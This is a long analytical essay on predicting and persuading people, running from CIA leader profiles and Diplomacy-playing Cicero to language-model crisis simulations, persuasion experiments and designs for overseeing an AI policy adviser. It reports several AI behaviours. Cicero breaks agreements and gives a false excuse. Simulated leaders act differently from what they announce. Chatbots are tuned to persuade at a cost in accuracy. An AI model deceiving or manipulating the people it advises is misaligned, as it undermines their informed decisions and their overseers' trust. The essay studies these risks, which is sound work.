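The minister can use an estimate of the general's beliefs in several ways. She can forecast what he will do and plan around it without trying to change his beliefs, for instance by moving the island's fishing families to the mainland because he will probably land. She can also try to correct his mistake by signalling truthfully that she would fight. But suppose her loss from a war would be 25, so that she would give up the island if he landed. Trying to convince him that she would fight would then be deception.

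Truthful signalling and deception both aim to raise *r* above 0.25, and both require some idea of its current value. A bluffing minister would announce that she will fight, just as an honest one would, so the general learns nothing from the announcement and stays at 10 per cent. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that leaders make threats credible by limiting their own future options. Putting troops on the beach does this, because the minister can hardly give up the island after the general's men have fired on them. A bluffing minister who sends real troops risks a war she does not want. She could send cardboard tanks instead, but whether they fool the general depends on how closely he looks.

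### The profiles for Camp David

In August 1978 President Jimmy Carter was about to host Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, for peace talks at Camp David. On a visit to the CIA, he asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". Eight days later the agency's director, Turner, sent him the first profiles with a covering note, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (1978).

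The agency could work that fast because a unit under the psychiatrist Jerrold Post had studied both men the year before. In *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*, Post (1979) explains that his staff read secret reports, biographies and interviews, but learned most from officials who had dealt with the leaders in person. These officials described Sadat as a man who loved the big picture and hated detail. When talks had stalled on technicalities, Henry Kissinger had often restarted them by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals. By 1978 Sadat was using the word "I" far more often, and Post's unit titled its new paper "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex". The unit suggested that his concern with his place in history would give negotiators leverage.

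Few American officials knew Begin, but he had written two autobiographical books. In one he described arguing with his Soviet jailers about the details of Soviet law. Post's unit portrayed him as precise, legalistic and increasingly inclined to oppose whatever others proposed. A third paper covered the trouble such different men would have negotiating with each other.

Much of this was a behavioural model. A negotiator who knows that Sadat avoids detail and Begin insists on it can discuss principles with one and exact wording with the other, without knowing why they have those habits. The "Nobel Prize complex" went further by identifying a vanity that others could use. The flattery was hardly secret, though. Post describes a lunch at which Sadat's wife sighed, "Oh no, here we go again," as Kissinger and Sadat praised each other's statesmanship.

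After the talks produced an agreement, Carter said of the profiles, "I wouldn't change a word." This is good evidence that they were useful to him but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Carter had read them before spending 13 days with the two men, which primed him to notice whatever fitted them. Post was also describing his own unit's success. Months before the talks, a senior official had suggested that Begin and Sadat should never be in the same room. That warning proved sound, as they argued so badly at Camp David that Carter soon kept them apart and carried drafts between them.

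When the briefing papers became public in 2013, Carter recalled a different benefit. According to Egypt Independent, he said they had shown him the full extent of the region's tensions and convinced him that American aims were too low, so he decided to seek a full treaty. The papers included political analysis as well as the profiles, and how much to ask for depends at least as much on what each country needs as on its leader's psychology.

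Carter made one of the summit's best-known personal gestures without any help from psychiatry. Begin had asked for signed photographs for his grandchildren, and on the last day, with the talks close to collapse, Carter brought them to him with each child's name written on. Carter's memoir describes Begin as visibly moved, and Begin later accepted a reworded letter on Jerusalem that removed the final obstacle. Carter certainly stirred Begin's emotions, but he did it openly and drew Begin's attention to the people who would live with the result, so on Noggle's account it is hard to call this manipulation.

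### Reading leaders from their speeches

Little is known about how often such profiles are right. Sullivan-Kwantes, Lam and colleagues reviewed the field for Canada's defence research agency in *Preliminary Investigation of Profiling Tools and Methods* (2011). They judged that portraits of the whole person, like Post's, are "difficult, if not impossible, to validate". The events that would test a profile happen only once and have many possible causes, and nobody can rerun them with a different leader.

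Profiles can also be too flexible to be proved wrong. A former colleague recalled for Brookings that Post went on to study Saddam Hussein during the crisis over Kuwait. In December 1990 Post told Congress that Saddam would not fight to the end if he had a way out, but would stop at nothing if cornered. Saddam stayed in Kuwait and war began in January. The profile fitted that outcome and would have fitted a withdrawal equally well, because the prediction depended on whether Saddam believed he had a way out. In 1993 the CIA made a claim that reporters could check. It told Congress that Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal, but the hospital had no record of him.

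Other researchers measure a few traits instead of the whole person. Operational code analysis began with Nathan Leites, who studied the beliefs of the Soviet leadership in the early 1950s. Alexander George, who later proposed multiple advocacy, turned it into a list of questions about how a leader sees politics and how he thinks one should act. Software now answers some of these by counting verbs. One index is

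(cooperative verbs − conflictual verbs) / (cooperative verbs + conflictual verbs),

applied to what the leader says other people do. A leader who describes others as helping or agreeing 74 times in 100, and as threatening or attacking 26 times, scores 0.48. The same sum for what he says about himself and his own side measures how cooperative his strategy is.

Dyson and Parent, political scientists at the University of Connecticut, applied the method to more than a million words by Vladimir Putin. They compared him with 11 leaders of major powers and five "rogue" leaders such as Saddam Hussein. On the first index, the leaders of major powers averaged between about 0.41 and 0.55, and the rogue leaders averaged between 0.06 and 0.24. They found that Putin's beliefs were broadly mainstream, except that he was extremely aggressive about terrorism and preoccupied with political control. They called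 him an opportunist rather than a strategist.

One objection is that speechwriters draft many of these words and leaders choose them for effect. Dyson and Parent checked part of this by comparing Putin's prepared remarks with his answers to questions. He sounded slightly more cooperative in the prepared remarks, but not enough to change the overall picture. Even with a correct description of his beliefs, an adviser would not know what he would do next. The study, whose data end in 2016, did not forecast that Putin would avoid a long and costly war, but an adviser who inferred this from the word "opportunist" would have been wrong in February 2022.

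Sullivan-Kwantes and colleagues conclude that trait methods have research behind them but show only a narrow part of a leader, and that no ideal method exists. Larger samples may help. PsyCL's *FAQ* describes a collection of trait scores drawn from the speeches of 130 leaders in 34 countries, and the University at Albany has scores for more than 700 leaders. Researchers could use these to test whether a leader's traits improve a forecast that already includes the country's alliances, military forces and past disputes. That would be more informative than testing whether traits predict anything at all.

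Policymakers may not want so much detail in any case. A senior American intelligence figure told a researcher on the Putin study that they feel able to negotiate with almost anyone if they know beforehand that he is mostly rational. In effect, they want to know whether they can rely on the table of payoffs to predict what he will do.

### Cicero

It is easier to test how well a machine predicts opponents in a game than how well a psychiatrist predicts foreign leaders, because a game ends with a score. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. No player can easily win without help, and no agreement is binding.

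In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a system that played Diplomacy in English against people online. It first predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose its own moves, assuming the others would partly imitate past human players and partly pursue their own advantage. A language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves, such as an offer to support an ally's attack. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in its league and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. It modelled the other players using their interests and a record of how people usually play, without a separate account of anyone's personality.

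Meta tried to make Cicero largely honest by tying its messages to moves it planned, but *AI Deception* (2023) lists cases in which Cicero broke agreements and made commitments it did not plan to keep. After a ten-minute outage, it gave a human player a false excuse about a girlfriend. The excuse may have come from imitating human chat, but it could still have made the player trust Cicero more.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that talk contributed little to Cicero's success at Diplomacy. In two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time, yet it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 territories, which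 could be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

Copies of the same program predict one another well, so they may have less to gain from talking than people do. But the results show that a system can forecast and beat opponents without being especially good at changing their minds. Later language models, however, are much better at conversation than Cicero.

### Chatbots that imitate leaders

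The CIA has built a tool closer to Post's profiles, which lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised the tool's quick and cheap development, but it gives no figures for the tool's accuracy.

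An analyst might use such a chatbot to rehearse a meeting, and a surprising answer could prompt her to check an assumption. Forecasting with it is riskier. If it has learned mainly from a leader's speeches, it will tend to repeat what he wants others to believe, including his bluffs. Like a simulated voter, it may also do worst when something new happens. Mulchandani had told Fortune (2024) that analysts need to know with certainty where information comes from, and a fluent answer in a president's voice makes that harder. The agency could test the tool by recording its predictions before summits, then comparing them with what the leader did and with a simple forecast that he would keep his previous position.

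### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well language models predict an opponent trying to outwit them. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

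| Model | Average forecast error, games without a deadline | Actions that matched announcements | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 72–75% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 72–75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit that, but it escalated sharply near the end of games with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. Claude had noticed that GPT-5.2 did not carry out an earlier nuclear threat, and predicted a nuclear demonstration, scored at 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic strike, scored at 850, and won.

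Claude had an accurate record of GPT-5.2's past restraint, but that restraint had depended on GPT-5.2 having another turn to recover. The adviser who forecast house sales from a temporary tax rise made the same mistake. Asking what GPT-5.2 stood to lose when the game ended would have been more useful than assessing its character again. Claude and Gemini both mentioned the danger in their reasoning before such defeats, but still forecast something milder.

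Psychological explanations could mislead too. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range of escalation it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne reads it as a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2 did not need to settle that question to expect Claude to exceed its announcements, since the pattern was visible in the record. Claude's opponents could see the earlier turns, yet they failed to adjust.

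Threats seldom worked. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 27 per cent led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. When a player used tactical nuclear weapons, the opponent backed down 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options.

The game's rules explain part of this. On each turn, the player who escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and territory decided the winner. Conceding therefore usually moved a player closer to defeat, and the game had no voters or allies to reward a leader for avoiding war. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effects. The models' forecasting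 failures are more informative than their rate of nuclear use, because all the models played under the same rules.

### Tests of foreign-policy advice

Several studies have examined what language models recommend in conflicts. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that they represented differences between opponents poorly. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and the models often recommended milder action to China or Russia than to the United States or Britain. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to nuclear proliferation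 and arms control.

A model that tends to escalate isn't necessarily giving bad advice. In the island game, sending troops is right if the general doubts the minister's resolve but disastrous if the general is proud. A better test would give a model both versions, with clues about the general scattered through the briefing, and check whether its recommendation changes. If it recommends troops both times, it is doing so out of habit rather than predicting how the general will react.

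### Whom a state may deceive

Most governments accept that they may deceive an enemy in war. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England to make Germany expect an attack at Calais. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but forbids soldiers to kill or capture an enemy by tricks such as pretending to surrender. The usual justification for deceiving an enemy is that the enemy is trying to do the same and has no right to an honest account of the other side's plans. Citizens do have a claim to an honest account because the government acts in their name, and the minister has one because the decision is hers.

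Governments sometimes tell an adversary the truth while deceiving their own citizens. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy privately promised Khrushchev that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, while his officials told the American public there had been no trade. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), found surprisingly few lies between governments, partly because rival states distrust each other too much for lies to work well. Leaders seemed more willing to lie to their own people, who were more likely to believe them.

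It is also hard to deceive a general without misleading others. If the minister tells parliament that the island has missiles when it has none, the voters hear the same lie. Her adviser can propose the bluff, but he has to tell her plainly that the missiles do not exist, or she may count on them when she decides whether to fight.

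## Whether predicting people is already a capability to manipulate them

An adviser who drafts a warning for the river town and one who helps the defence minister bluff a general both need a model of how people will respond. An adviser who can predict the effect of every possible message can presumably also choose the one that makes its audience do what he wants. On that reasoning, the ability to predict people's reactions is already an ability to manipulate them, and an AI system good enough to advise on public policy would have it whether or not its developers intended it.

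### From forecasting to searching

Write *r*(*m*, *x*) for the change that a message or policy *m* produces in a person or group *x*. If a radio warning raises the share of residents who intend to leave from 60 to 70 per cent, *r* is 10 points. An adviser with two draft warnings works out *r* for each and gives the minister both figures. A persuader looks for

*m*\* = argmaxₘ *r*(*m*, *x*),

the message with the largest predicted effect among all those he could send. The adviser and the persuader can use the same model. The persuader uses it more often and sends whatever it ranks highest.

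How much he gains depends on how widely the drafts differ and how good the predictions are. Suppose the real effects of possible drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the predictions follow another and have a correlation of ρ with the real effects. If he writes *k* drafts and sends the one with the highest prediction, he beats a randomly chosen draft by an average of

ρ × *s* × *c*ₖ,

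where *c*ₖ is the average height of the largest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.63 for twelve and 3.24 for a thousand. If *s* is 3 points and ρ is 0.5, choosing between two drafts gains 0.8 points, choosing among twelve gains 2.4, and choosing among a thousand gains 4.9. A long search may do worse than this in practice, because it tends to turn up drafts that exploit the model's errors and have no special effect on the residents.

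How dangerous a response model is also depends on what kinds of *m* it covers. The elasticity that predicts house sales takes a tax rate as its input, so nobody can use it to choose the wording of a message. A government could use it to find the most popular tax rate. That may be bad policy, but voters would get the rate they were promised.

Another difference is how specific *x* is to each person. A persuader who must send everyone the same message can achieve an average effect of at most maxₘ avgₓ *r*(*m*, *x*). If he can send each person a different message, the maximum is avgₓ maxₘ *r*(*m*, *x*). Personalisation can add at most the difference between the two. Suppose a warning about blocked roads moves residents with cars by 10 points and those without by 4, while a warning about buses moves them by 6 and 12. If the groups are equally large, the bus warning is the better single message,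 with an average effect of 9 points. Sending each group the warning that works better on it raises the average to 11. If the bus warning had worked better on both groups, personalisation would have added nothing, however much the persuader knew about each household.

The aim of the search matters too. An adviser who wants residents to know that the levee has a 35 per cent chance of failing can choose the draft that should leave their estimates closest to 35 per cent, but a persuader who wants the town empty can use the same predictions to choose the draft that should leave their estimates highest. A developer's good intentions therefore cannot make the model safe, because anyone who gets hold of it can change the aim.

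Finally, a persuader needs a way to reach the people being modeled. The CIA's psychiatrists could describe Sadat but had to rely on Carter to talk to him. An AI adviser may talk to the minister every day, but it reaches the residents only through her broadcasts, which journalists and opponents also hear.

| Model | What it covers | Whom it describes | What the search is for | Access to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
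| House-sale elasticity | Tax rates | All homeowners | Revenue | None |
| Model that ranks draft warnings | Messages | Residents on average | The most departures | One public broadcast |
| Chatbot trained on the minister's ratings | Messages | One minister | Her approval | Daily and private |

The claim that predicting people amounts to manipulating them is plainly false of the elasticity, but it is nearly true of the chatbot, because only the chatbot can influence a particular person unobserved.

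Research on a simple game shows how easily prediction can be turned into persuasion. In Shapira, Madmon and colleagues' *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, people play against a bot that acts as a travel agent. The bot sees seven reviews of a hotel with their scores, and shows the player the text of one. The player scores a point for accepting a good hotel or refusing a bad one. Shapira and colleagues collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people to train a model that predicts how people will respond to unfamiliar bots. They aimed only to predict, but they describe earlier work by Raifer and colleagues (2022), who used such predictions in an artificial travel agent. That agent searched for the reviews likely to get the most hotels accepted, whether or not the hotels were good.

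One of Shapira and colleagues' bots follows a "greedy" strategy of showing the player the best review of each hotel. The bot has no model of the player, and every review it shows is genuine, but it can still mislead her by leaving out the others.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The largest test of these ideas so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The researchers used a politically balanced set of 707 positions and measured effects as the difference, in points on this scale, between these participants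 and people who had no such conversation.

The researchers built a response model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, so the persuader's search for the largest *r* was carried out one reply at a time. With two open models, whose inner workings the researchers could adjust, choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third.

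They also trained the same two models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. That added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Predicting responses and choosing among replies had a larger effect. This is strong evidence for the claim, since the researchers could change opinions simply by using a model that forecasts those changes to rank replies.

According to Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the method raised the smaller open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. A persuader could run a model of that size on a laptop, although in this case a version of GPT-4o scored its replies.

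The method had a smaller effect on leading commercial models. It had no detectable effect in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, for a weighted average of 0.63. The researchers suggest that these models write replies that are too similar, which would make *s* small in the formula above. They also think their method understates what prediction could do, because all 12 replies followed the same instruction, and a search across different strategies would have produced more varied replies.

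### Personal data and plain information

Giving chatbots personal data about participants made them only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that individual psychology is not the main source of persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it into the chatbot's instructions. They trained chatbots on conversations labelled with those details and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party. They gave the same data to the model that ranked the replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and no method in any experiment added more than 1.

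Even the chatbots without personal data had some information about each participant from what she wrote. The model that ranked replies also had the conversation so far. The figure of 0.43 therefore measures the effect of adding personal data to the information already in the conversation. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message. Some of that difference may come from answering each person's own objections, and some from the conversation containing more arguments.

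The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. The basic one, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60 points, 27 per cent more. Two techniques that rely more on psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences through sympathetic, open-ended questions.

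| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ranking replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply information, compared with the basic one | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Ranking replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 (possibly chance) |

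The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted much of its persuasive effect. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Ranking the replies also made the open models use 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that ranking added. This estimate is crude, because a claim may not add the same amount of persuasion in both comparisons, but it suggests that the response model was selecting replies with better claims or better wording, not just more claims.

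### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model to check 466,769 claims and judged 81 per cent of them accurate. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. That version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Ranking replies by predicted effect lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points.

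The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that produces many facts runs short of true ones.

A minister would still be given the chatbot's inaccurate claims. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in their experiments. It would also make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

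### Debaters at the same speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the AI systems to supply information and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

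The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 fewer than the AI in the same experiment.

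In another condition, the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. This cut its average reply from 294 words to 55 and raised its response time from under a second to 92 seconds. The constrained AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the AI's advantage had come from understanding each participant better, it should have kept some of that advantage in short messages.

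The constraint cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at spotting inaccuracy, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied.

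The constrained AI was also slower, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more facts from the effect of less time to think of objections. Either way, the AI did not need to know the participant well.

### An adviser who knows only about floods

These results suggest that keeping an adviser ignorant of the minister's psychology may not protect her from manipulation. An adviser with an excellent domain model can produce almost unlimited checkable claims about rivers, soil and past floods, and can send them to her much faster than she can read them.

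The experiments do not directly test an adviser that knows only about levees. Language models learn a great deal about people from the text they train on, and the models tested had instructions to persuade. A system that knew only about levees might not know which facts sound alarming, but a human engineer who wanted an evacuation would, without any special knowledge of the minister.

Suppose there are 40 relevant facts about the river tonight, 20 reassuring and 20 alarming, and the engineer presents only the alarming ones. By Bayes' rule, the minister should multiply her odds that the levee will fail by

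P(he presents 20 alarming facts | it will fail) / P(he presents 20 alarming facts | it will hold).

Suppose an adviser could find 20 alarming facts on any wet night. If the decision-maker learns nothing more from their details, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should not change her mind. If she counts the facts instead, she may order an evacuation.

Whether persuading people with many claims is manipulation depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues give several explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add some weight, in which case an adviser whose claims are true and fairly chosen is informing the minister. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, regardless of their content. An adviser who lengthened his list for that reason would be exploiting a weakness in the minister's judgement.

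They also suggest that a person who receives more claims is more likely to meet the argument she is most receptive to. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being that argument, the probability of including it is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. An adviser who can send every argument does not need to know which one will work on her. This would help to explain why personal data added so little in the earlier experiments. It also suggests that knowledge of the individual would be more useful to an adviser who has room for only two or three arguments, as advisers to ministers usually do.

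### Nine minutes and nine years

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk briefly to a stranger, whereas an adviser may work for one leader for years. An AI system that briefs a minister five times a week for four years sees how she reacts to about 1,000 briefings. The participants in the personalisation tests supplied only a rating, a written explanation and nine facts. The gain of 0.43 points therefore came from little information about each person. More information might produce a much larger gain, but it might also add little. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews improved predictions of people's opinions, but not of their choices in games.

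When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An adviser consulted every day could renew the effect before it faded. The researchers leave repeated conversations to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the effects would add up or wear off.

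Other differences favour the minister. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and a flood minister may know a lot about levees. Unlike the participants, she can also compare the AI's advice with rivals' advice and with what later happened. But a long relationship with the AI may make her trust its advice when she should check it.

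An opinion given in a survey is also easier to change than a decision. Earlier research by some of the same team found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the team's 2026 study, however, an AI instructed to describe what donations achieve did persuade people to give real money, though the stakes were much lower than in a decision such as evacuating a town. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

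A change of opinion does not show manipulation either. The researchers assigned the positions, so a participant who moved 13 points may have moved towards a better or worse view. They cite other studies in which AI talked people into and out of conspiracy beliefs. The same skill can therefore correct a minister's mistake about the levee or give her a new one. To measure manipulation, researchers would have to compare how well a system persuades people of true and false claims, and check whether people still agree once they see the facts it left out.

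### What "close" means

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space here means all possible versions of an AI system, arranged so that similar designs lie near one another. A small error may lead developers to build a neighbour of the design they intended, so they should prefer a design whose neighbours are also safe. In one of the essay's examples, somebody has put a minus sign in front of the system's goal. This error does less harm if the goal is to solve abstract puzzles than if it concerns what people want.

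A model that predicts how people respond to messages is close to a capability to manipulate them. An adviser may use it to choose the warning that should leave residents' beliefs nearest the truth, but with one sign reversed, it would choose the warning that leaves them furthest from it. Hackenburg and colleagues made an existing chatbot more persuasive by adding only a model to score its replies. With the house-sale elasticity, the same reversal would produce an absurd tax rate, which any official could see. "Human modelling" covers both cases, so it is too broad a term for the claim that predicting people is already a capability to manipulate them.

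Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted that modelling people makes manipulation easier, but argued that a useful AI system has to know a lot about what people want. Each yes-or-no fact about their wishes can halve the range of things the system might do, so ten such facts can pick out one evacuation plan from 1,024. A system without these facts would be safer in one respect but much less useful. He also thought the issue mattered much less than whether the system had the right aims.

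The argument is convincing about the minister's goals, which an adviser needs to know before recommending an evacuation. But he can know that she would accept 2,000 lost working days to prevent a death without having a response model that predicts which sentence will make her sign. Knowing her goals does give him some power over her, because he can make a forecast vague enough to stay below her threshold. He does not need to know her fears, however, to serve her well. Shah's argument therefore shows that a useful adviser must know something about people, but not that the adviser must be able to predict the effect of every message on them.

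In a recorded conversation in 2021, Shah and Garrabrant narrowed their disagreement. Shah proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought the rating depends mainly on the system's task. A system trained to design better transistors would learn mostly about transistors, even if people judge its work, while one trained for sales would learn about people. Policy advice includes both forecasting the river, which is near the bottom of this scale, and writing the minister's broadcast, which is near the top.

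Garrabrant replied that judging a system's work can itself teach it about people. If supervisors assess its reasoning as well as its results, it learns what kinds of reasoning they like. Shah agreed that this was a real drawback and said he had begun with a stronger claim. But he still thought that good supervision would protect people better than keeping the system ignorant of them. He also worried that a sufficiently capable system with goals of its own would learn about people anyway, without having been taught to care what they want.

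Garrabrant also explained that by "close" he had come to mean, more specifically, that supervisors would find it hard to tell whether a system was modeling people or manipulating them. This worried him more than the possibility that a system which models people would spontaneously start to manipulate them. Supervisors might be able to check that a system is thinking about physics and not about people. If they allow it to think about people, they have to distinguish honest thoughts from manipulative ones, which he considered nearly hopeless. Shah agreed that this is harder, but he was more optimistic about the available methods, such as looking for signs of deception inside the system and testing what it would do in other situations. Much of their remaining disagreement was about how well such methods will work.

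The experiments give each of them some support. A supervisor who watched the chatbot choose among 12 replies would have seen only 12 scores. She could not have told from these whether a reply might have scored highest because it was clearer, because it contained a better fact, or because it contained a false one. This is the difficulty Garrabrant described. But the researchers did not need to read the chatbot's internal reasoning to discover that ranking replies had lowered accuracy by 2.22 points, because they could check its claims against the facts.

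Fact-checking would not catch an adviser who misleads the minister with true statements, such as what the last evacuation cost. To catch this, a supervisor would have to ask the minister afterwards how likely she thinks the levee is to fail, and compare her answer with the forecast.

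## Limiting what an adviser knows about people

A supervisor may be unable to tell from a briefing whether its writer informed the minister or manipulated her. The supervisor can instead restrict what the writer knows about the minister, or what it can do with that knowledge. Some of these restrictions are old, but all of them make the advice somewhat less useful, and the writer tends to learn about the minister anyway.

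### Options without a recommendation

The adviser can list the options with their consequences and leave the choice to the minister. It then doesn't need to estimate her values or persuade her to accept a recommendation. Suppose that at 5 p.m. the levee has a 35 per cent chance of failing. As before, the town would lose 20,000 working days in a full evacuation, and 50 people would die if the levee failed with everyone at home. The adviser has also worked out a smaller evacuation, of only the hospital patients and the residents of the lowest streets. This would prevent 30 of the 50 deaths, and the town would lose 4,000 working days.

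| Order | Expected deaths | Working days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 17.5 | 0 |
| The hospital and the lowest streets move | 7 | 4,000 |
| Everybody moves | 0 | 20,000 |

The minister would give up 2,000 working days to prevent one death, so for her the losses in the three rows are equivalent to 35,000, 18,000 and 20,000 working days. She should order the smaller evacuation, which has the lowest total. Her successor would give up 800 days per death, which makes the totals 14,000, 9,600 and 20,000, so he should order it too. The adviser did not need to know either rate to help them choose.

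But the adviser still chooses the rows. If it leaves out the middle one, the minister will evacuate everybody and her successor will evacuate nobody. An adviser that knows her rate, perhaps from her speeches, can therefore steer her with a table whose figures are all correct. It would help to let rival departments add rows, which is a small version of multiple advocacy.

She also has to do more of the work herself, with an hour left. Five measures that she can take or leave produce 32 combinations. The adviser can safely delete any combination that is worse than another in every column, since nobody who cares about those columns would choose it, but she has to choose among the rest.

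### One briefing for every reader

A ministry can require the adviser to write a single text for the minister, the mayor, the opposition and any later inquiry. The adviser then cannot tell one reader that the levee is probably safe and another that it probably isn't. The same rule would have stopped AlgorithmWatch's chatbot from giving two German politicians' offices opposite accounts of the evidence on regulation.

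Advice written with little knowledge of its readers suits them less well, and some may leave it unread, as some presidents did with the CIA's reports. A ministry can reduce this problem by issuing the same content as a map, a table and a page of prose, and letting each reader pick.

Giving every reader the same text protects against persuasion less than it seems to, since personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. And if only the minister can sign the order, an adviser seeking her signature will tailor the shared text to her. Once she asks a follow-up question, readers also no longer get the same text, unless the others receive both the question and the answer.

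### Separating the forecaster from the writer

Another design splits the job between two systems. One forecasts the river and is never given information about who will read the result. The other has information about the minister and writes the briefing, but cannot change the forecast.

On the night of the flood, the forecaster enters a 35 per cent chance of failure in a log at 4 p.m. The writer knows that the minister prefers maps and still has the noon figure of 5 per cent in mind. It produces a map and a page that opens with the new figure and explains how the river has changed since noon. Before the page reaches her, a simple program checks its figures against the log. This check would stop an adviser from telling her 95 per cent to get her to believe 35.

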